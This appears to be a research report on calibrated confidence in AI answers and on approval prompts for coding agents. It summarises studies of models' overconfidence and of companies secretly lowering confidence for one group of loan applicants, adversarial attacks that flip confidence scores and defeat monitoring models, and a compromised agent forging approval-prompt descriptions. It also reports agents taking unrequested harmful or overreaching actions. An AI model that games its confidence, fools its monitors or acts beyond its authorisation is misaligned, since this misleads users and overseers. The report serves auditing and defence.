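Average calibration can also hide the errors that matter most to users. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on mathematical proofs and found an average calibration error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. At the highest confidence level, where users are most likely to accept an answer unchecked, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini's was 0.12. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 0.13 and an error of 0.05 at the highest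 level, although it got only 41% of the answers right. Some other models were usually off by 70 to 90 points.

The largest gap between stated and actual success for a leading model comes from an unusually hard task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50% every time.

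Letting the model choose the problems probably widened this gap. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 conjectures, but it estimates 60% for 100 of them and about 4.4% for the other 900. Its estimates average 10%, which is correct, but if it attempts only the 100 it rated highest, it is overconfident by 50 points on those. The same overconfidence can occur when a user generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

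These tests used different questions, so their figures can't be used to rank the models. The tests also can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence is an honest error or something that its training rewarded.

### What training and business reward

Whether a system gains from an honest number depends on how someone scores it. Let p be the true chance that an answer is correct and r the confidence that the system reports. The expected Brier loss is

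p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. Any other report, higher or lower, increases the expected loss. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Now suppose that the system instead earns one point whenever a user accepts its answer, and that users accept anything marked 80% or more. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the results are:

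| Reported confidence | Expected Brier loss | Expected acceptance points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1 |

The Brier rule favors reporting 60%, while the acceptance reward favors any number from 80% up. A company that sees acceptance as a sign of quality might train its system on records of which suggestions users accepted, and this would favor inflated scores even if nobody intended to deceive users.

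A large enough penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive to inflate estimates. Suppose each accepted answer earns one point, but loses five if it is wrong. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns an average of 1 − 5(1 − p) points when accepted. This is positive only when p exceeds 80%, so inflating the estimate for a less reliable answer no longer gains points. But if users notice only half of the wrong answers, inflation gains points whenever p exceeds 60%.

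Adding a small acceptance reward to a proper scoring rule can also distort estimates. Suppose users accept answers rated 80% or higher, and a developer trains a system on the Brier score plus a bonus of 0.02 for each acceptance. Raising a report from p to 80% increases the expected Brier loss by (0.8 − p)², which is less than the bonus when p is above about 66%. The system would therefore report 80% for every answer whose true chance of being right is between 66% and 80%. If the true chances were spread evenly over that range, only about 73% of these answers would be right. An auditor could look for a cluster of scores just above the level at which users tend to accept.

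A similar incentive affects the tests that developers use to compare models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. Four of the ten use a language model to grade answers, and it may accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

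Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both answer the same 70 correctly. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 30, while Model B guesses and gets 6 right.

| Grading | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 70 | 76 |
| A wrong answer loses 1 point | 70 | 52 |
| A wrong answer loses 9 points | 70 | −140 |

Model B wins under the usual grading despite its 24 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t and a matching penalty. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

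p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p > t. The penalties of 1 and 9 in the table correspond to targets of 50% and 90%. (For a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

Kalai and colleagues make a strong argument about incentives, but they did not train models under the two kinds of grading and compare their confidence. Their proposal also rewards a model for deciding correctly whether to answer, rather than for displaying an accurate percentage. To decide correctly at every target, a model would need a good estimate of its chance of being right, but it might never show that estimate to the user.

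Part of the case rests on a difference between pretraining and later training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. This is also a proper scoring rule. For an event with a 60% chance, reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.67 and reporting 90% gives 0.98. If a model assigns too much probability to a whole class of outputs, scaling those probabilities down reduces its loss, so pretraining tends to correct the error. Later training often uses other rewards and need not preserve this calibration.

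Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that uses rewards. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters of multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this stage and less so afterwards. The comparison did not cover percentages that the model states in its answers. It shows that later training can damage calibration, but not that a preference for confident answers was the cause.

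*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives that reason, citing earlier work. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use these preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to get high scores. The language model can therefore raise its score by sounding sure. This explanation is plausible and fits Steyvers and colleagues' suggestion about long answers, but the paper offers no new measurement of how large the effect is.

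There is also evidence that training does not have to make models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on preferences reduced some false answers, including common misconceptions. In *ConfidenceBench*, the best models' confidence was within about 7 points of their accuracy, even though their developers had given them extensive later training. Rewards for sounding sure may well contribute to overconfidence, but developers can evidently limit it.

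### Feigned uncertainty

A company can also benefit from understating its model's confidence. For example, a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants without openly rejecting them could make its model report low confidence for that group, then send those applicants through a long review that many of them abandon. A regulator counting rejections would not notice, and the lender could describe the practice as caution.

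*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a company could lower its model's confidence for a chosen group without making the model less accurate. The tests used several datasets, with one group chosen in each. In the loan data, the group was applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. In the income data, it was married people in professional jobs, and in the photographs, it was white men whose age the model had to estimate.

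| Dataset | Share in the group | Overall accuracy, before and after | Overall ECE, before and after | Error at the targeted confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Age from photographs | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |

Accuracy barely changed, so an auditor who tested only accuracy would have missed the manipulation. Overall calibration could also be misleading, since the manipulated loan model had an ECE of 0.029, lower than that of any language model in *ConfidenceBench*. The problem was visible only at the confidence level that the manipulated model gave the affected applicants.

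Rabanser and colleagues propose a check in which an auditor supplies cases with known outcomes, runs the company's model on them, groups the results by confidence level and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. The model fails if the difference in any group exceeds a published tolerance. To stop the company from substituting false scores, the check uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the company prove that the scores came from its model without revealing how the model works.

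The check worked on the models the researchers tested, but only when the auditor's cases included enough people from the affected group. It became less reliable as the researchers removed more of those people from the data. Smaller reductions in confidence were harder to detect, but they were also less useful to a dishonest company. A model that fails the check is not proof of intent, because a model can be underconfident about a group by accident.

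Computing time may limit the method more. The proof took about 0.4 seconds per applicant for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 applicants. The estimated time for the age model was 333 seconds per photograph, or almost four days for 1,000. Language models are generally much larger, and the researchers did not test any. Without the proof, an auditor could still compare a language model's confidence with outcomes, but would have to trust that the company had supplied the model its customers use.

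### Interference by outsiders

An outsider may want to make a wrong answer look safe or a right one look doubtful. Two studies measured how well confidence scores resist such manipulation. One tested percentages stated by language models, and the other mainly tested scores that developers compute from a model's internals.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports that deliberately altered inputs reduced the confidence stated by GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model. The alterations lowered confidence on anywhere from under 5% to 85% of questions, depending on the method and on how the researchers asked for the confidence. On those questions, it fell by about 20 points on average. For GPT-4o, a larger model, two methods lowered confidence on 38% and 47% of questions, by 11 to 12 points.

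These drops are somewhat hard to interpret because the models often changed their answers as well, and lower confidence in a worse answer may be justified. The study also tested only attempts to lower confidence, not to raise it.

Another result suggests confidence can also stay too high. On inputs designed to cause wrong answers but not to alter confidence, the models became less accurate, but their stated confidence fell by at most 5%. In a separate test, removing most of the words from a question changed average confidence by less than 15 points. The models' confidence was therefore stable partly because it was insensitive to changes that should have lowered it.

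The defenses that Obadinma and Zhu tested were largely ineffective. Two of them, which rewrote or varied the input before the model saw it, also changed the stated confidence for 34% to 100% of untampered prompts, depending on the defense, the dataset and how the model was asked for its confidence. A developer who used them would need to retest the calibration. Filters meant to catch tampered prompts missed most of them in the majority of cases.

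Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found more severe results than the first study in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They tested four models that answer questions about images. They made small changes to the images that left every word of each answer the same, and measured the effect on seven kinds of confidence score. Before the changes, the median AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across the combinations of model and question set. Afterwards, it was 0.09 or lower in all of them. An AUC that low means wrong answers nearly always scored higher than right ones.

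That result is for an attacker who knows which answers are right. The researchers also tested two of the seven scores against an attacker without this knowledge. The AUC still fell below 0.5 in every combination, which is worse than guessing.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues then simulated a system that accepts an answer only when its confidence is above a fixed level. In the worst case, the interference made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After the researchers adjusted for each model's normal error rate, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers in 8 of the 12 combinations. When the interference directly targeted the score the system used, this happened in all 12. A user who relied on such a score would be misled in the same way, and could not tell from the answer, because it had not changed.

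Training the score to resist interference did not solve the problem. The researchers had decided in advance that a score must be informative on normal images and keep an AUC above 0.55 on altered ones. None of the trained scores met this standard, and the closest reached 0.536 on altered images. For one model, a trained score had an AUC of 0.865 on normal images and 0.061 on altered ones. Stronger protective training raised the AUC on altered images to 0.385 but lowered it on normal images to 0.629.

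A separate model that judged the answers held up better, but only while the attacker could not reach it.

| Attacker's access to the separate model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| No interference | 0.655 |
| None | 0.571 |
| Sees only whether it accepts each answer | 0.601 |
| Sees its scores | 0.480 |
| Full access | 0.287 |

The separate model had an AUC of 0.571, only slightly better than guessing, but the answering model's own score was near 0.05 on the same images. The table suggests that openness conflicts with security, because attackers could use risk estimates displayed to everyone to find inputs that score well.

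The experiment gave the attacker large advantages. The attacker had full access to the answering model and controlled the image. The models were small (2 to 12 billion parameters), and anyone can download them. Image changes made for one model did not transfer well to others, and ordinary image compression removed between a quarter and two-thirds of the range over which the attacker could move the score. The main results also leave out two kinds of confidence score, percentages stated by the model and agreement between repeated answers, so they do not show that every kind is equally easy to reverse.

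Manipulation can also affect the information shown alongside an estimate. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes earlier research showing that a compromised AI agent can forge the description of an action in an approval prompt.

### What an audit needs

Users rarely notice a distorted score unaided, as the photograph experiments showed, so someone else has to test it. An auditor needs answers that can be checked for correctness and that the developer did not use to build or correct the estimate. Rabanser and colleagues note that using data the developer has never seen makes the test harder to cheat, but such data takes more effort to collect. If the developer supplies the data, the auditor has to trust the developer to choose typical cases.

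The test also needs many cases. To measure how often answers marked 90% are right to within 2 percentage points, an auditor needs about 860 answers if the mark is accurate. Ten subjects and four levels of confidence make 40 groups, which would take about 35,000 answers at 860 each. If the auditor applied an ordinary 5% significance test to each group, a perfectly calibrated system would have an 87% chance of failing at least one of them, so the tolerance has to allow for chance.

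It is still worth reporting results separately by subject, because errors in different subjects can cancel out in the overall result. In this hypothetical audit, the system gives each of the 1,000 answers an estimate of 90%.

| Subject | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| Everything else | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The overall calibration error is zero, but if the patient with the grapefruit question sees 90%, her real risk of a wrong answer is 28%, nearly three times the 10% the display implies. Rabanser and colleagues' loan experiment shows that a deliberate distortion can go undetected in much the same way. An auditor cannot test every possible group. Good candidates include those where errors do the most harm and those where a company would gain from a distortion.

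Results by level of risk matter because most of an agent's actions may be harmless, and these would dominate any average. Actions marked "safe" therefore need a separate test, with thousands of cases if harm is rare. The audit should also cover answers that a system or user has selected for their high scores, since Khaitan and colleagues found a large error among the problems that a model had chosen for itself.

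Researchers have tested this part of an audit fairly well. The language-model studies above compared stated confidence with known outcomes, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reported errors at separate confidence levels. But these studies used benchmarks, whose questions may differ from those users ask. They also measured the percentage a model gives a researcher, which may differ from the estimate a product displays after its developer has adjusted it.

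Testing on ordinary questions provides little evidence about whether an estimate can be manipulated. Obadinma and Zhu found that confidence fell only slightly on inputs designed to cause wrong answers, but much more on inputs designed to lower confidence. An audit therefore needs to include attempts to manipulate the estimate itself. Khanmohammadi and colleagues have shown that such tests are practical for images, at least when the tester has full access to the model.

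The audit would also be more credible if a separate system produced the estimate. A separate estimator need not repeat the mistakes of the system it rates, and its developer can train it without rewarding it when users accept outputs. The image experiment gives some evidence that separation protects against outsiders. However, the separate models did worse on normal images, where they averaged an AUC of 0.655, below the answering models' own scores. A company that profits when users accept outputs could still inflate a separate estimator's results, so protection against business incentives would require a different owner or an outside check. None of these studies tested an estimator with either safeguard.

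An audit result also applies only to the model version that the auditor examined. *ConfidenceBench* measured a calibration error of 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.141 for 4.5 and 0.069 for 4.6. A correction fitted to version 4.5 could easily be too strong for 4.6. Rabanser and colleagues' proof likewise covers one fixed model, so a company that replaced the model would need a new proof.

Repeating the whole audit after every update would take a lot of work for products that change often. A developer could instead rerun a smaller set of cases and order a full audit if the results changed by more than chance would explain. It is still unclear how large that smaller set should be, because these studies compared versions or tested a single one and did not follow a deployed product through its updates.

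## Approval prompts in use: what people do before an AI agent acts

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands as well as write code, already show users approval prompts many times a day. The user allows or refuses an action before the agent carries it out, so the prompt is a natural place to show a risk estimate. Recent studies of prompts without risk estimates show how much attention people give them.

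### What the prompt shows

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the model's requests, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The program compares each request with its own rules and the user's settings, then allows the action, refuses it, or pauses to ask the user. The user can approve the action once or refuse it, and can often tell the agent not to ask again about similar actions.

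*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that three, including Anthropic's Claude Code, asked before editing files in the user's project, while the other three, including OpenAI's Codex, edited them without asking. Because products ask about different actions, their approval rates are hard to compare, as they were for the browser warnings.

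The prompt usually shows a command but not its effects. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displayed a chain of commands that few people could read at a glance. Short commands can hide even more, such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A build command can start a script hidden in a third-party package, and that script could copy the user's login keys. Even a careful reader can't see this in the prompt, and a risk estimate based only on the command's text would miss it too.

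Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review, or lack of it, was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31, some of which also belong to the first group, the prompt was uninformative. Among the reports that made clear whether the user noticed the harm, almost one in five involved a user who noticed late or not at all. Such users would find it harder to learn from experience that a risk estimate was wrong. The reports show how approval fails but not how often, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

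### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through without reviewing each command.

A high approval rate alone doesn't establish that users are inattentive. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who judged danger perfectly and had no other objections would approve 99.9% of prompts. To measure attention, researchers need to know which commands users should have refused.

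Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But users often reject a plan to ask for a better one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers revised plans with the agent because changing a plan was easier than repairing code later. They also set limits in advance and reviewed finished work, but rarely watched the agent work. Plans are also written in ordinary language, and users see far fewer plans than commands. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 3% and 39%.

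Users' settings are better evidence that people want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. People in those sessions would not see a risk estimate shown inside a prompt.

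### Planted dangerous commands

Anthropic also ran a study in which it knew which command people should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

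Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an agent's action. The results below are inferred from the published totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught only 5% of the commands it missed.

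Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it varied the timing at random. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Repetition also can't fully explain the approvals, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

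The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where they lost nothing if a file was deleted. The laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and it published the results in an announcement without a full account of the method. It did not report the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked in this study, so the 89% figure is hard to judge, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

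Testers paid little attention to plain prompts, but the published account describes no group who saw the classifier's estimate beside the prompt, so the study does not show whether displaying the risk would have helped. Testers who followed the classifier's judgment every time would have stopped 89% of the commands, but the study gives no evidence on how many would have followed it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker than the tester study because an AI model graded the harm and the two kinds of session may have differed in their users and tasks. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions of one kind, that would also lower its percentage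 without making it safer.

### What developers say they do

Two independent studies suggest that the problem extends beyond one company's product. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and those who did not (67%).

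Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who were more concerned about risk were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their requests, but no more likely to use safeguards such as limits on the agent's access.

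These answers don't show that awareness makes people careless, because people who work with agents on more demanding projects may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey also measured habits rather than mistakes, and approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible. Still, a general worry about agents, like a general warning, is little help to a developer deciding which of fifty commands to read closely.

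Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share who read carefully may be lower, since people in the Android survey described earlier overstated their caution.

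Respondents described sensible reasons for looking more closely. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent requested permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. They were more willing to allow actions with a narrow scope or in an isolated environment. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to allow read-only access, which can't damage a file but can leak its contents, and a leak can't be undone. Leaks accounted for 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues studied.

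Participants also cared about whether they could reverse an action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show this. In the decision theory described earlier, being able to reverse an action changes the loss from an error but not its probability. If checking takes 1 minute and a mistake loses 500 minutes of work, the user should check whenever the risk exceeds 0.2%. If a backup cuts the loss to 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 10%. A prompt that showed only the chance of an error would leave out the size of the loss, which the user also needs to decide whether to check.

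Some developers want to see an action's effects as well as the command. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven action types, including destructive commands, without close review. The researchers suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check, although these developers may simply be more careful. They leave it to future experiments to test whether previewing an action's effects would improve approvals.

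In the same survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A risk label like Visual Studio Code's would not show that the agent had misunderstood the task.

### Informing, blocking and choosing when to ask

A developer can use an estimate of an action's risk without showing it to the user. The product can block the action based on the estimate, or use the estimate to decide whether the action needs an approval prompt.

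Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier mainly to block actions. File reads and edits inside the project usually go ahead without review, and most other actions go to the classifier. A fast first stage passes most of them and sends the doubtful ones to a slower second stage. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode returns to manual prompts.

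In tests described in the engineering post, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

As a rough example of what each use of the estimate would require from the user, suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. Assume the classifier flags 89% of the dangerous actions, as in the tester study, and 0.4% of the safe ones, and that users never refuse a safe action.

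| Method | Prompts | Dangerous actions carried out | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action; users refuse 13.6% of dangerous ones | 100,000 | 86 | 0 |
| Block flagged actions | 0 | 11 | 400 |
| Ask about flagged actions; users refuse 15% of dangerous ones | 489 | 87 | 0 |
| Ask about flagged actions; users refuse 90% of dangerous ones | 489 | 20 | 0 |

Asking users only about flagged actions removes more than 99% of the prompts. About 18% of the remaining prompts are for dangerous actions, compared with 0.1% before, so users have much more reason to read them. But unless users do read them and refuse dangerous actions more often than the testers did, the selective prompts save time without preventing any more harm.

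Blocking flagged actions may be better than asking users about them, even if users refuse 90% of the dangerous ones. With the earlier losses of 1 minute for a check and 500 minutes for a dangerous action, asking is worthwhile only if wrongly blocking a safe action wastes more than about 12 minutes. Anthropic reports that after a wrong block, the agent usually makes just one more attempt. Asking makes more sense when the agent has no other way to finish the task.

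Users also know what they meant to authorize, which the classifier often gets wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the history of those changes. If a prompt described the danger the classifier had detected, the user could say whether she intended it. The drawback is the number of prompts. The classifier's more cautious first stage missed only 6.6% of the real dangerous actions, but it flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones, about 21 times as many as the full system.

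Anthropic says auto mode may be a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes. A risk estimate could be most useful to these users because they still read approval prompts.

Visual Studio Code, a released product, informs users with an experimental risk badge in its approval prompts. We did not search for other products that show risk levels in approval prompts, or for data on how such displays affect decisions, so both may exist.

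### Selective prompts and rules written by users

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested selective asking in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were needed for the tasks they had assigned. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

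One group approved every action. For a second group, an AI model decided in advance which actions needed a prompt. A third group wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model chooses when to ask | User's own rules |
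|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time in seconds, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The model's choices of when to prompt were close to ideal. Its prompts covered all seven unrequested actions and only three of the necessary ones, so unrequested actions made up 70% of prompts, compared with 39% when every action required approval. Yet people blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Every group saw the same description of each action, with no recommended answer. Choosing better when to prompt therefore reduced the number of prompts but did not make people more selective, at least when the prompts gave no reason for concern.

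The group with its own rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the group that had to approve every action, by 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The difference from the model's group was about 15 points and was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". They had good reason to choose "ask", because three of the four categories contained both necessary and unrequested actions. A rule against all spending, for example, would have stopped the lounge pass but also the airport ride they had asked for. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt.

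It is less clear why people with rules approved so often. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to people more willing to say yes. That can't explain the whole result, because the rules group also allowed more unrequested actions overall. The groups may have differed from the start, since Yan first assigned people at random but later placed all new recruits in the rules group to even out the group sizes.

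Not every approval was a mistake. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of it. The experiment measured whether people kept the agent to its assigned task, not whether they prevented harm. People in all three groups felt similarly in control, although the groups differed in what they allowed.

### Deciding when to check a chatbot's answer

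A chatbot's answer usually arrives without an approval prompt, so users have to decide whether to check it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always checked the answers, 51% said they checked some and 11% said they never did. The 38% may be too high, because some people who claimed to check everything also accepted the chatbot's summaries uncritically.

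A quarter of the users said they decided whether to check an answer based on the consequences of a mistake. They checked answers for a university essay or for work, but not simple facts or matters of little personal importance. One respondent was more likely to check when an error would have a greater impact, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical. The impact of an error corresponds to the loss in the checking threshold, and the other two factors help a person guess how likely an error is.

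Users can often judge how much a mistake would matter, but they are worse at guessing whether an answer is wrong. Several people relied on intuition and checked only when an answer seemed strange, although Steyvers and colleagues found that people are poor at spotting wrong answers from the text alone. An accurate confidence score would give users information they lack. Some respondents asked for one, and one in five wanted the chatbot to cite its sources consistently.
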